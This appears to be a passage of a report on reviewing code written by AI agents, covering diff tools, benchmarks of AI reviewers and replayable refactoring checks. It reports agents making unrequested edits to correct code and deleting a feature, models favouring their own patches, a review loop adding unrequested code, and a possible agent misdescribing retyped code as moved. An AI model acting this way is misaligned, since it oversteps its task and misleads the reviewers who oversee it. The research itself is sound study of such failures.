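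RefactoringMiner's benchmark consists of 988 real Java commits, of which 800 fix bugs and 188 contain refactorings. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis spent six person-months establishing the right matches for each commit by inspecting the output of several tools and correcting it where necessary. All the tools did well on the bug fixes, which were mostly small, but their results differed widely on the refactoring commits.

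| Refactoring commits, matching whole statements and declarations | RefactoringMiner 3.0 | Five other versions of tree diffs |
|---|---|---|
| Reported matches that were correct | 99.7% | 90.2–93.3% |
| Correct matches that the tool found | 99.5% | 70.9–75.7% |
| Commits with every match correct | 82.4% | 5.9–14.9% |

Even RefactoringMiner made at least one error in about one in six refactoring commits. The share of perfect diffs fell to 70.2% when the researchers also counted matches between parts of statements, such as the two sides of a comparison. The same team built the tool and the benchmark, and limited the benchmark's refactoring commits to those that changed one or two files. The large refactorings that agents produce could be harder to diff accurately.

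The newer *CodeMapper* (Hu and Pradel, 2026) doesn't use syntax trees, so it works in any language. A developer selects a piece of code in one version, and the tool finds the corresponding piece in another. It runs all four of Git's diff algorithms, looks for moved code and exact copies of the text, and chooses the candidate with the most similar content and surroundings. It found exactly the right piece in 71.0% to 94.5% of cases, depending on the dataset, and took 2.3 seconds on average. This would suit a reviewer who wants to check one suspicious function, but they would have to identify that function themselves.

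### What happened when reviewers used one

In *RAID*, Brito and Valente (2021) tested a refactoring-aware tool in everyday work. RAID adds an "R" button to GitHub's diff beside each refactoring it detects. Clicking the button opens a window that shows the old and new code side by side and marks only the remaining differences. RAID's detector, RefDiff, lists the types, functions and other elements in each version, then matches them by fixed rules (*An Empirical Study on the Impact of Change Granularity in Refactoring Detection*, 2026).

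Eight developers at a company that makes software for musical products used RAID on four Go projects for three months in 2020. Of their 325 pull requests, 84 contained refactorings.

| Refactoring | Median lines to review on GitHub | Median lines to review in RAID |
|---|---|---|
| Moved function | 14.5 | 2 |
| Extracted function | 113 | 55 |

Most of the moves would have been awkward to follow in an ordinary diff. Of the 32 in the study, 23 moved code to another file, and eight of the other nine moved it at least 40 lines. RAID usually produced its results within two minutes of a pull request being opened, while the automated tests were still running.

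All eight developers called RAID an improvement on GitHub's diff. One wrote that it helped when code "was just moved without major changes". Another noticed refactorings that the tool missed. Brito and Valente checked the moves and extractions by hand and found that 10 of them (13.2%) were false detections.

Developers clicked most on the refactorings that an ordinary diff shows worst. They clicked 60% of the buttons for moved structs (Go types that group related data), 29% of those for moved functions and 13% of those for changes to a function's name or parameters. Each moved function had a button at both its old and new locations, so the share of moved functions that somebody inspected may be well above 29%. Still, some moves probably went through without anyone opening the comparison. When developers opened it for a moved function, they kept it open for a median of 3.55 seconds, which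 is long enough to look at two marked lines but not to think hard about them.

The researchers used the number of lines as a stand-in for mental effort and didn't measure defects found. They proposed a controlled experiment as the next step. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis mention earlier experiments in which tree diffs helped professional developers understand complex changes. But a reviewer who understands that an agent extracted a function can still miss that `>=` became `>`.

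There is demand for this kind of help. In an earlier survey that Brito and Valente summarise, 33 of 35 developers said that refactorings can slow down the review of other changes, and 32 thought automatic detection could help. *Code Review Practices for Refactoring Changes* (AlOmar, Mkaouer and Chouchen, 2022) compared 5,505 reviews of refactorings in OpenStack, a large open-source project, with the same number of other reviews. The refactoring reviews took significantly longer and usually led to more discussion.

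### Wrong matches, missing parsers and slow runs

A wrong match can mislead a reviewer more than a plain list of deletions and additions, because it shows a specific change that never happened. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis describe a commit to Crate, a database, in which a developer moved two methods to another file. GumTree compares one pair of files at a time, so it matched the moved methods with two unrelated methods that were new to the original file, as though the developer had renamed them. A reviewer would then compare each method with the wrong original.

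Tree diffs can also mismatch short, repeated statements. In 76% of the benchmark's commits, the same statement, such as `break` or `continue`, occurred more than once within a method. In the museum's altered `load_bookings` function, a tree diff could pair the surviving `break` with the wrong original, as Git's `plain` colouring does. RefactoringMiner reduces this risk by checking whether the neighbouring statements also match.

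Tree diffs need a parser, a program that turns text into a syntax tree, for every language in a project. Even the museum's repository contains Python, JavaScript, settings files and documentation. Parsers can also fail on new language features or on code with a syntax error, which an agent may well submit. In BDiff's evaluation, GumTree failed on 69 XML files and reported no difference in another 128 cases because only the formatting had changed. Reviewers usually want formatting changes left out, but leaving them out would be wrong for a file in which the spacing has a meaning that the parser ignores.

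Speed is less of a problem than it used to be. RefactoringMiner took less than 0.8 seconds for each bug fix in its benchmark and more than a second for only five of the refactoring commits. Unusual files can still be slow to process, and BDiff couldn't finish one Python file full of numbers within an hour. A review site would need a time limit, after which it would show the ordinary diff with a note explaining why.

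### When a correct label hides a mistake

Suppose the museum's review page replaces the 14 marked lines with the message "Extracted `group_total` from `print_receipt`" and folds the new function. The message is true, but the reviewer can't notice the lost discount without unfolding the code, and the message gives them a reason to leave it folded.

AlOmar and colleagues describe RefactorInsight, a tool that automatically folds refactorings in a code editor's diffs. Another tool, ReviewFactor, separates refactorings from other changes so that people can review each in its own pass. Brito and Valente point out that it is unclear how ReviewFactor treats a refactored function that also contains small edits. Such functions are common. In a study that Alikhanifard and Tsantalis cite, developers had edited or further refactored 46% of refactored elements in the same commit.

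Agents make this risk more serious because a model may have retyped a block that the tool labels "moved". Tools that accept near matches, as they must to follow edited code, will apply that label even if the retyped block contains an error.

A safer label would show how much the program has compared. "Moved, identical" should appear only if the two texts match character for character, apart from a uniform shift in indentation. Any other move should have a label such as "Moved, 1 line changed", with that line visible without a click. RAID's comparison window shows such lines well, but reviewers have to open it. Tools can reasonably fold identical blocks, but folding other moved blocks is dangerous because it hides the changed lines.

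For a rename, the tool can apply the new name to the old code and compare the result with what the agent wrote. In the receipt function, replacing `t` with `total` removes most of the differences inside the calculation but leaves the one between `>=` and `>`. The tool should also list places that still use the old name, because the diff doesn't mark lines the agent failed to change. RefDistiller, which AlOmar and colleagues also describe, similarly checks six kinds of refactoring for incomplete or otherwise faulty changes and shows where the problem is.

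Even the label "Moved, identical" describes only the text, so it would not reveal a problem like the reordered login check. A function moved to another file may also refer to a different variable with the same name. A reviewer can skip rereading an identical block word by word, but still has to check whether it works in its new place.

The experiment suggested earlier for coloured diffs, in which one word is changed inside a moved function, could also test these labels. If people found fewer errors with the labels than without them, the tool would be saving time but making the review worse.

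### Why most review pages still compare lines

GitHub, the open-source review system Gerrit and Meta's internal tool all compare lines of text using Myers' algorithm, according to Alikhanifard and Tsantalis. Lu and colleagues attribute the popularity of text-based tools to their speed, reliability and ability to work on any text file. A platform with millions of users can't choose a parser for every language they might write in, and an occasionally clumsy diff is better than one that sometimes fails to appear. Review comments are also attached to numbered lines, so a different kind of display would affect commenting as well as how changes are coloured.

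Familiarity also affects whether these diffs help reviewers. Three of the five engineers in BDiff's evaluation found GumTree's output hard to understand, even after an introduction. They might have changed their minds after a month of use, but if a platform switched everyone over, all its reviewers would have to go through that adjustment period.

Programmers can install difftastic, an open-source tool by Wilfred Hughes, to replace Git's usual display in a terminal. It parses several dozen languages, ignores most changes in formatting and marks the exact parts of a line that differ, which makes it very useful for re-indented code and small edits. If it can't parse a file, or if the comparison grows too large, it compares the text instead. But it only matches code that appears in the same order in both versions, so a moved function still appears as removed in one place and new in another.

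For the Sketch change, Git's `--color-moved` option would have helped more than difftastic or BDiff, because it matches moved lines across files. RefactoringMiner could in principle do better when an agent also renames variables during the move.

Platforms could offer any of this alongside line diffs. RAID ran its detector in the background and added buttons to GitHub's existing page. A site could do the same, showing the changed lines of each moved block directly on the page and keeping the ordinary diff one click away for anyone who doubts the match.

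## Can AI reviewers catch what people miss?

AI reviewers can catch many bugs that people miss. In a test on 1,000 changes to open-source projects, the best one found 64.2% of the bugs that people had noticed only after the merge. But in another test, every AI reviewer approved at least 45% of the faulty patches written by agents. Teams already rely heavily on these tools. In the comparison by Duma and colleagues, more than half of the reviewed agent pull requests had only AI reviewers.

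### What an AI reviewer works from

An AI reviewer is a language model instructed to look for problems in a change. The simplest kind receives the diff and writes comments in one go. Others also receive the full text of the changed files, a description of the task or the test results. The most capable are agents that can search the whole repository and run code.

An AI reviewer that receives only the diff can't check the code outside it. When the museum's `member_discount` function began to return 0.2 instead of 20, the change broke a line in the gift shop's code, which nobody had edited. A model with only the diff could at best warn that other code might depend on the old value. An agent with access to the repository can search for the function's name and find the shop's line. It can also search for uses that a rename missed.

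Some systems instead retrieve code that seems related and add it to the diff. According to *AACR-Bench* (2026), when the retrieved code is irrelevant, the model reliably catches only problems visible in the diff itself, such as spelling errors. The system should also compute the diff with an ordinary program, since language models were unreliable at this in BDiff's evaluation.

Many AI reviewers filter their comments before anyone reads them. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the company's product runs several agents in parallel to look for bugs, checks each suspected bug to remove false alarms, and ranks the rest by severity. It then posts a summary and comments on specific lines, but leaves approval to a person.

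### How many real bugs do they find?

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed in 98 open-source projects. Reviewers had found half of the bugs before the merge, and the other half were found afterwards. Each AI review agent received the repository, the change and its description, and ranked its findings by severity. It succeeded if at least two of three language models judged that one of its top five findings matched the known bug.

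| Model | Bugs people found before the merge | Bugs people found after the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% |

The last column best shows what AI reviewers can add, because those bugs got past whatever review the changes had. Opus 5 came only five months after Opus 4.6, so the figures will soon be out of date. Agents did better than the human reviewers on severe bugs and reliability problems, but worse on code that would be hard to maintain.

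The agents had trouble with much the same changes as people do. They were less likely to find a bug in a large diff or in one that mixed several kinds of change. Their odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff. On 800 further tasks from two large private repositories at one company, performance fell by as much as 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs in those tasks were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. The private code also can't have been in the models' training data, whereas some of the open-source fixes may have been.

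*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents will replace human inspection, partly because an agent can read full files, all the tests and the project's history, while a person reads a diff. This access is an advantage, but it isn't enough to ensure that agents find bugs. In the benchmark, agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and ran code in about 8% of their steps.

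Comments and descriptions can mislead AI reviewers too. In one change to Selenium, a browser-testing tool, every model endorsed a faulty condition because the code comment and the pull request both described what it was supposed to do. The Sketch team thought a misleading comment had contributed to its agent's copying error, and the same comment could have misled an AI reviewer.

Results were much lower on another benchmark, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), which used 174 known bugs from 11 Python projects. The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini and revised their own reviews, found about a third of the bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, although the language models that scored its comments rated 78.0% of them useful. A team could therefore be pleased with a tool's comments without knowing that it misses most bugs. The two benchmarks used different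 models, bugs and instructions, so the gap between their results doesn't measure progress.

Anthropic's figures cover the comments its product makes, not the bugs it misses. The company reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. It also reports that engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, though engineers may ignore bad comments without marking them. Anthropic put the average cost at $15 to $25 per review, while Opus 5 cost about $3 per review in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues.

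In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic staff described letting AI alone review changes to the product's "outer layers". They did this gradually over more than six months, and people still review the most critical code. When a pull request causes an incident, the team adds it to a test set for future versions of the reviewer. This is good practice, but the set can only include mistakes that somebody noticed.

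### How often do they reject correct code?

Every task in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues contains a bug, so it can't show how often agents object to correct code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested for both missed bugs and objections to correct code, using 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's original tests, but the researchers classified 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. The AI reviewers could read the repository and run their own tests. The researchers also varied the models' effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers.

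| Model | Wrong patches approved, low effort | Wrong patches approved, high effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% |

Suppose a team receives 600 patches, of which 100 are wrong. At the rates for Opus 5.5 on high effort, the reviewer would reject 55 of the wrong patches and about 29 of the 500 correct ones. Of the patches it approved, 91% would be correct, up from 83% before review. This is a useful improvement, but the reviewer would still approve 45 wrong patches.

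The reviewers may have done better than these figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so approving them may have been reasonable. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software puts agents' changes through this kind of review.

Other tests found AI reviewers too strict. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 12 current models reviewed hardware designs. The models each rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, and all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. A reviewer's error rates on one kind of code may therefore be a poor guide to its error rates on another.

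False alarms do more damage when an agent acts on them without asking anyone. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents were told to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 64% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 made unnecessary edits in 80% and deleted the new feature in the other 20%. The instruction to fix the code probably encouraged these changes. When a separate checking program reported nothing to fix, the same models left the code alone every time.

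### What developers say about AI review

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Microsoft, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and analysed survey responses from 2,590. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI for review. Among those asked about its effects, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster.

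But people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests than people who didn't. The researchers suggest that heavy workloads lead people to adopt AI, which seems more likely than AI review causing the difficulty. A survey like this can't show how the same people would have coped without AI review.

Among respondents, 54% found that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, 53% found the comments too long or complex that often, and 46% worried as often that relying on AI had made their own review insufficient.

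The survey also asked which changes to the review process had helped most, apart from AI review itself. Respondents could choose two.

| Change to the review process | Had used it or seen it used | Named it among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Reviewers get more context on the author's intent | 36% | 26% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
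| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| A pull request must be ready before anyone reviews it | 41% | 15% |

Respondents likewise rated a check before human review as the most helpful way to use AI for review. These are opinions, and Newman and colleagues did not measure whether the changes reduced missed bugs. Still, the two leading answers make sense for code written by agents, because the person who assigned the task may not have read the code and the reviewer may not know what that person asked for.

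In the same survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. That is a good use of people's time if AI reviewers handle the details well, but the altered word in the Sketch outage was the kind of detail that people would now leave to the AI.

### Do the author and the reviewer make the same mistakes?

A second reviewer helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two reviewers who each miss 40% of bugs will both miss 16% of them (0.4 × 0.4) if their misses are independent, but 40% if they always miss the same ones. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an author and a reviewer from the same model family are closer to the second case, because they share training data and, without a specification, both reason from the code alone.

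LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 people, and 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code that those agents had written (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that ...*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Most respondents (82%) said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code, although 58% said reviewers understood the intent but not every detail.

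In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), the most direct evidence on self-review, models rewrote old code in a modern style and then judged whether their rewrites preserved its behaviour. The behaviour had changed in 262 cases, and the models approved 83 of them (31.7%). Five models missed almost none of their own errors, while five others missed between 20% and 100%. A team therefore can't know whether self-review works without testing the model it uses. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) also found that models rated patches as more correct when the patches were their own.

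Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a review by a different model adds more than a second review by the same one. Song used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. According to the experiment's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the material. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%.

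However, that combination did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Because the errors were planted, the experiment also can't show whether a model overlooks its own mistakes. The records for the same-model reviews were incomplete, and Song excluded one set of them.

Even models from different companies may share errors. Song cites a 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models. On one set of mostly multiple-choice tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors. If this holds for code review, switching to another company's model could become less useful as models improve.

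### When AI reviewers argue with each other

*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) uses two copies of the same model, one to review the code and the other to criticise the review. They exchange text until they agree, and the coding agent makes edits only after that. On 500 real bug reports and feature requests, this raised the share solved from 71.6% to 75.2%, using about 4.5 times as many tokens.

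The arguing sometimes made a patch worse. One task was to add an option for writing tables in Astropy, an astronomy library. Without review, the agent solved it with a 24-line patch. With review, the first copy asked what would happen if someone called the table's `read()` function separately. The critic did not object that this was outside the task, so the agent added a `read()` method and removed an existing setting. The patch grew to 32 lines and failed the tests. When this happens, the person approving the change has to read code that nobody requested.

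The two copies could also agree too easily. In one review, the critic raised a real bug, the reviewer dismissed it confidently without citing any code, and the critic gave in. Qiu and Gill then required the copies to support their objections and replies with specific code. This raised the system's score from 0.457 to 0.533, on a scale from 0 to 1, on a separate test that compared the AI's comments with those of human reviewers. A single reviewer scored 0.495.

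### Would an AI reviewer have caught the Sketch error?

None of these studies directly tests whether an AI reviewer notices an altered word in a moved block or a rename that missed one use. The closest is *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026), which collected 226 faulty refactorings made by the automatic commands of Java code editors, including 32 that moved a method and 14 that renamed one. GPT-5.4 received the whole program before and after each refactoring, and correctly identified 93.8% of the refactorings as causing a compilation error or a change in behaviour.

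This is less impressive than it looks, because 185 of the 226 caused compilation errors. A model that always answered "compilation error" would have scored 82%. GPT-5.4 must still have recognised at least 27 of the 41 changes in behaviour and written a test that exposed each one. But the programs had at most 28 lines, and the set included no correct refactorings, so the results don't measure how often the model raises false alarms. The faults also came from editors applying their rules wrongly, not from a model miscopying a word. *RefModel* (2025) found that language models can identify types of refactoring about as well as specialised tools. But a model could correctly label the Sketch change as a move and still miss the altered word.

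An AI reviewer should have some advantage over a person here, because it has both copies of a block in its input and doesn't have to remember 60 lines while scrolling. Researchers could measure this by extending the experiment suggested earlier for human reviewers, giving AI reviewers some functions moved intact, some with one word changed, and some with a misleading comment beside the changed word. A second set could contain renames that missed one use. At Opus 5's average of about $3 per review, 200 reviews would cost around $600.

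## Can an edit be checked without reading every line?

A program can check many mechanical edits, such as moving, renaming or reformatting code, so people don't have to read every line and can concentrate on those that are supposed to change what the software does. A program that compares two texts only checks whether they match, but it does so reliably, whereas an AI reviewer's opinion of a change may be wrong.

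### Moving code without retyping it

The Sketch outage began with a model retyping code that it was meant to move. With a clipboard, like the one Sketch then gave its agent, the model only has to write a short instruction. For the museum's `load_bookings` function, it might look like this:

```
cut    tickets.py   lines 40-54
paste  agency.py    after line 12
```

An ordinary program copies the characters, so `break` can't become `continue` during the move. But the program can't check whether the model chose the right lines. If the model had cut lines 40 to 53, the pasted function would have been missing its last line, `return bookings`, and would return nothing. The model can also retype the code instead of using the clipboard.

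The command `git mv tickets.py sales.py` renames a whole file without changing its contents. Because the old and new files are identical, Git shows a rename with no changed lines. Other files may still import `tickets`, though, because Git doesn't update them.

Code editors can rename something across a whole project with a language server, a program that analyses the project and works out which code refers to which name. Kiro's *Refactoring made right* describes how Kiro, an AI coding tool, lets its agent use the same commands as a human user. The agent's rename tool checks that the rename is possible, gets a list of every edit needed across the project, and applies them all. In Kiro's example, renaming one function affected eight uses and three imports in four files. An agent that searched for the old name and edited the text missed some of them, while the rename tool updated them all in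 one step. A second tool moves files and corrects the imports. This is the vendor's own account, and it gives no failure rates. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a similar design, with four editing tools that work through language servers.

A language server can't update the names in last year's saved tickets. For Python, Go and Java, Kiro also depends on whichever language server the user has installed.

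Some edits have no ready-made command, so the model has to type the new text. *Multi-Agent Coordinated Method-Level Refactoring of Rust Code* (2026) describes a system that accepts such an edit only if it quotes the text it replaces, that text occurs exactly once, and the files haven't changed since the system first read them. This prevents misplaced edits but doesn't check what the model typed. *Beyond Text Editing* (2026) proposes replacing text edits altogether with a library of operations, each with stated guarantees about the resulting code.

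### An exact move can still change behaviour

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Small Language Models in Detecting Refactoring Bugs* (2025) gives a small Java example. The code editor Eclipse moved a method from one class into a class that inherits from it, and the program's output changed from 10 to 20. The method contained the call `super.k()`, which runs the parent class's version of `k`. The method's new class had a different parent, so the same call ran a different version of `k`. Eclipse should have altered the line but copied it unchanged.

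Editors check for such problems before they carry out a command, but most check only some of the necessary conditions. The 226 faulty refactorings that Gheyi and colleagues collected were reported in three major Java editors between 2005 and 2024. *Bugs in the Shadows* (2025) summarises an earlier analysis of 518 bugs in the same editors, which also found 130 previously unknown bugs in their latest versions. These bug counts don't show how often a typical rename goes wrong.

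Newer operations may fail more often. *Formalizing and Automating Fine-Grained Move Refactorings Across Methods* (2026) tested a tool that moves individual statements between methods, and the edited code compiled in 93.3% to 97.0% of cases. The compiler would catch the rest before review, but an edit that compiles can still change behaviour, as the Eclipse example shows.

### The model chooses and the editor carries it out

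A model with exact refactoring tools still has to decide what to move. In *Leveraging LLMs, IDEs, and Semantic Embeddings for Automated Move Method Refactoring*, Batole, Bellur and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o which methods in a Java class belonged elsewhere. About 80% of its 2,016 suggestions were invalid.

| GPT-4o's suggestion | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named a destination class that didn't exist | 793 | 39% |
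| Named a real class that the method couldn't move to | 443 | 22% |
| Chose a method that couldn't move without other changes | 371 | 18% |
| Valid | 409 | 20% |

MM-Assist uses the editor's checks to remove impossible method moves. The model ranks the remaining suggestions, and the developer picks one. The editor then moves the method and updates every call to it, so the model never generates the moved code.

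The checks can show that a move is possible, but not that it is a good idea. The researchers compared MM-Assist's suggestions with 210 moves that developers had made in open-source projects in 2024. For methods that belong to an object, in small classes, the developers' choice was among the tool's top three suggestions 80% of the time, compared with 33% for the best earlier tool. The figure for MM-Assist fell to 36% in large classes, and to 15% to 18% for static methods, which can go almost anywhere in a project. A suggestion that differs from the developers' choice may still be sensible, and 30 people who used MM-Assist on their own code for a week rated 82.8% of its suggestions positively.

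Bellur and colleagues found the same gap between choosing an edit and executing it when they gave Claude Code access to rename commands. On ten groups of related renames, Claude Code found 27% of the names that developers had changed, and only 21% of its own renames matched theirs. An exact command applies a rename correctly even if developers don't want it. In the researchers' own tool, people approve each rename before it is applied, and 20 developers accepted 91% of its suggestions over a week.

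None of this helps someone reviewing the finished pull request much unless they know which tool the agent used, and the diff doesn't show that.

### Running the change again

One way to tell the reviewer is to submit the command along with its result. Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network, calls such commits scripted diffs. The museum's rename from `price` to `price_paid` could have this commit message:

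```
scripted-diff: rename ticket.price to ticket.price_paid

-BEGIN VERIFY SCRIPT-
sed -i 's/ticket\.price\b/ticket.price_paid/g' *.py
-END VERIFY SCRIPT-
```

The script replaces one piece of text with another in every Python file. An automatic check goes back to the version before the commit, runs the script and compares the result with what the author submitted. The two must be identical, as Bitcoin Core's *Developer Notes* explain. The reviewer reads one command instead of 30 changed lines. If the agent had also changed a discount by hand, the script wouldn't reproduce that edit and the check would fail.

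The reviewer still has to judge whether the script is right. This one would update `ticket.price = 0` in the refund code, which the agent missed earlier, but it would not update a function that names the ticket `t`. The `\b` marks the end of a word, which prevents the script from turning `ticket.price_list` into `ticket.price_paid_list`.

Until June 2026, Bitcoin Core's check had a gap, which hodlinator pointed out in *lint* (2026). It only compared the files the script produced with those in the commit, so a commit could pass even if the script had failed, as long as both had the same incomplete result. The gap could not let unscripted edits through, but a reviewer might have believed that a rename had happened when the command had failed. The first fix caught a failure only in the script's last command, and another developer proposed a stricter version the next day. `git-generate`, a similar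 tool that rsc (2020) published, stops at the first command that fails.

The Git project does this less formally. According to Schindelin's *Programmatic patches (transform commits)* (2022), contributors put the exact command that made a change in the commit message, so any reviewer can run it and compare the result. If the main branch has changed since, contributors can rerun the command instead of resolving conflicts by hand. This method suits very large changes best, and Google's *Large-Scale Changes* says tools almost always generate such changes there.

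A refactoring command in an editor leaves no script, but the author can list the steps. *Refactoring Practices in the Context of Modern Code Review* (2021), a study at Xerox, recommended that authors state the type of each refactoring, the code it applied to and the result, so that reviewers can reproduce it. People rarely do this, but an agent's software could produce the list automatically from its record of the commands it ran. The record should come from that software and not from the model, which might describe a retyped function as a moved one. Because a submitted script can run any command, the check should run it without access to passwords or live data.

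### Moving first and changing afterwards

Replay works only if the mechanical edit is in its own commit. Linus Torvalds gave Linux developers the same rule for moved code long before coding agents existed. According to Linux Today, he considers it bad form to move code and change it at the same time. He says authors should first move the code intact, apart from trivial adjustments such as import lines, and then "do the actual changes to the code as a separate thing," as quoted in LXer's *Linux*.

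If an agent has to move the function `load_bookings` and make it retry a failed connection once, the first commit should contain only the move. A program can check that nothing else changed, and the second commit, which adds the retry, is a diff of a few lines. If both changes were in one commit, the program would find differences but couldn't identify which ones the user had asked for.

An agent can label a commit "move only" and still change a word in it, so the label needs checking. Reviewers also have to look at the commits one at a time, because GitHub's main view of a pull request combines them, which makes the small edit hard to see among the moved lines again.

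### Comparing a moved block with its original

A program can also compare the old and new copies after the fact, however the agent made the edit. This loop prints tickets and stops if the printer goes offline. An agent has moved it from `tickets.py` to a more deeply indented place in `printing.py`. The diff shows these lines under the first file:

```
-    for ticket in tickets:
-        if not printer_ready():
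-            log("printer offline")
-            break
-        send(ticket)
```

And these under the second:

```
+        for ticket in tickets:
+            if not printer_ready():
+                log("printer offline")
+                continue
+            send(ticket)
```

The comparison takes four steps:

1. Collect every run of removed lines and every run of inserted lines in the whole pull request, whatever file they are in.
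2. Find the smallest indentation in each run and subtract it from every line. That is four spaces for the removed loop and eight for the inserted one. Both now start at the left margin, and the lines inside keep their relative positions.
3. Pair the runs that have the most lines in common. Here four of the five lines match.
4. Run an ordinary diff on each pair and show only what differs.

The reviewer would see this:

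```
moved from tickets.py to printing.py, indented 4 more spaces
-        break
+        continue
```

This diff marks two lines instead of ten. When a block of n lines is moved and k of them are altered, an ordinary diff marks 2n lines and this one marks 2k, so a 60-line move with one changed word also produces only two marked lines. Git's colouring of moved lines also shows which line changed, but the reader still has to scroll through all 120 lines to see it.

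The program subtracts the same amount of indentation from every line, so it would still show the change if the agent had moved `send(ticket)` out of the loop. It should also match each removed block to only one inserted block, so that it doesn't accept both copies of an error message that was pasted twice.

With those two rules, the program either matches a line exactly or displays it. It can pair a block with the wrong original, which usually gives the reader extra differences. It can't detect whether an identical line still does the same thing. If the agent moved the loop into a helper function and the loop contained a `return`, that `return` would now exit only the helper, and the function that called it would keep running.

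### When only the formatting should change

An agent that reformats a project may touch thousands of lines. Comparing syntax trees can show whether it changed anything else. In Python, this takes one line:

```
ast.dump(ast.parse(old)) == ast.dump(ast.parse(new))
```

A program can compare the syntax trees of a Python file before and after an edit. The trees match if the agent only wrapped long lines or added blank ones, but differ if `save(booking)` has moved out of its loop. Black, the Python formatter, makes a similar comparison on its own output by default.

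Python's syntax tree leaves out comments, so an agent could rewrite every comment in the project and still pass a check that compares syntax trees. A code review site should therefore show changed comments separately, since a wrong one can mislead the next person or model that edits the code.

With a compiled language, a program can build both versions using the same compiler and settings, then compare the output byte by byte. If the machine code is the same, the two versions behave identically. Some variable renames pass this check because variable names often don't survive compilation. The build has to leave out dates and line numbers, which would make the files differ even when the machine code is the same. Many harmless edits also change the machine code, and those still need another check.

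Willison describes a project that uses the same test to reconstruct the lost source code of an old video game, *Snowboard Kid*. Coding agents revise C code until it compiles to exactly the original instructions. The code is also meant to resemble what a programmer of that era might have written, because code that passes the test can still be hard to read.

### Running the old and new code side by side

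When an agent has rewritten code more freely, the text and syntax trees will differ, so the remaining option is to compare what the two versions do. The simplest method is to run the same tests on both, as *SemaDiff* (2026) does for each commit. A test written for one version may not run on the other if the commit renamed a function, so the tool tests unchanged code that calls the changed code.

Tests often miss error paths because somebody has to make the error happen. With three tickets, A, B and C, the two versions of the printing loop behave like this:

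| Printer | With `break` | With `continue` |
|---|---|---|
| Works throughout | Prints A, B and C | Prints A, B and C |
| Goes offline before B and stays off | Prints A, logs one error | Prints A, logs two errors |
| Goes offline before B, then recovers | Prints A, logs one error | Prints A and C, logs one error |

An ordinary test covers only the first row. A test of the second row would also pass if it checked the printed tickets but not the log.

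Tests often miss some of a program's behaviour. *Exceptional Behaviors* (2026) found that, of the methods that raised an error at least once while a project's tests ran, half did so in at most 10% of their calls. *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores* (2026) found that 17.5% of behaviours had no test, even in projects whose tests ran most of the code. The figure ranged from 6.6% to 29.3% across ten projects, and developers had overlooked errors and empty inputs, among other things.

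A program can generate more inputs than a person would think of, and compare the outputs of the old and new code without anyone working out the right answers. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, used this method on code that six language models had simplified or made faster. They ran each pair of versions on 1,000 or 2,000 inputs and counted any difference in output as a failure. They excluded refactorings that didn't compile or ran too long. Of the 3,538 that remained, between 19% and 35% had changed the code's behaviour, depending on the model. About 22% of the faulty refactorings (202 of 933) passed the existing tests.

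The models are old (the best is GPT-4o) and were rewriting short exercises, so the failure rate may not apply to current agents. The share of failures that the tests missed is more useful here because it depends partly on the tests.

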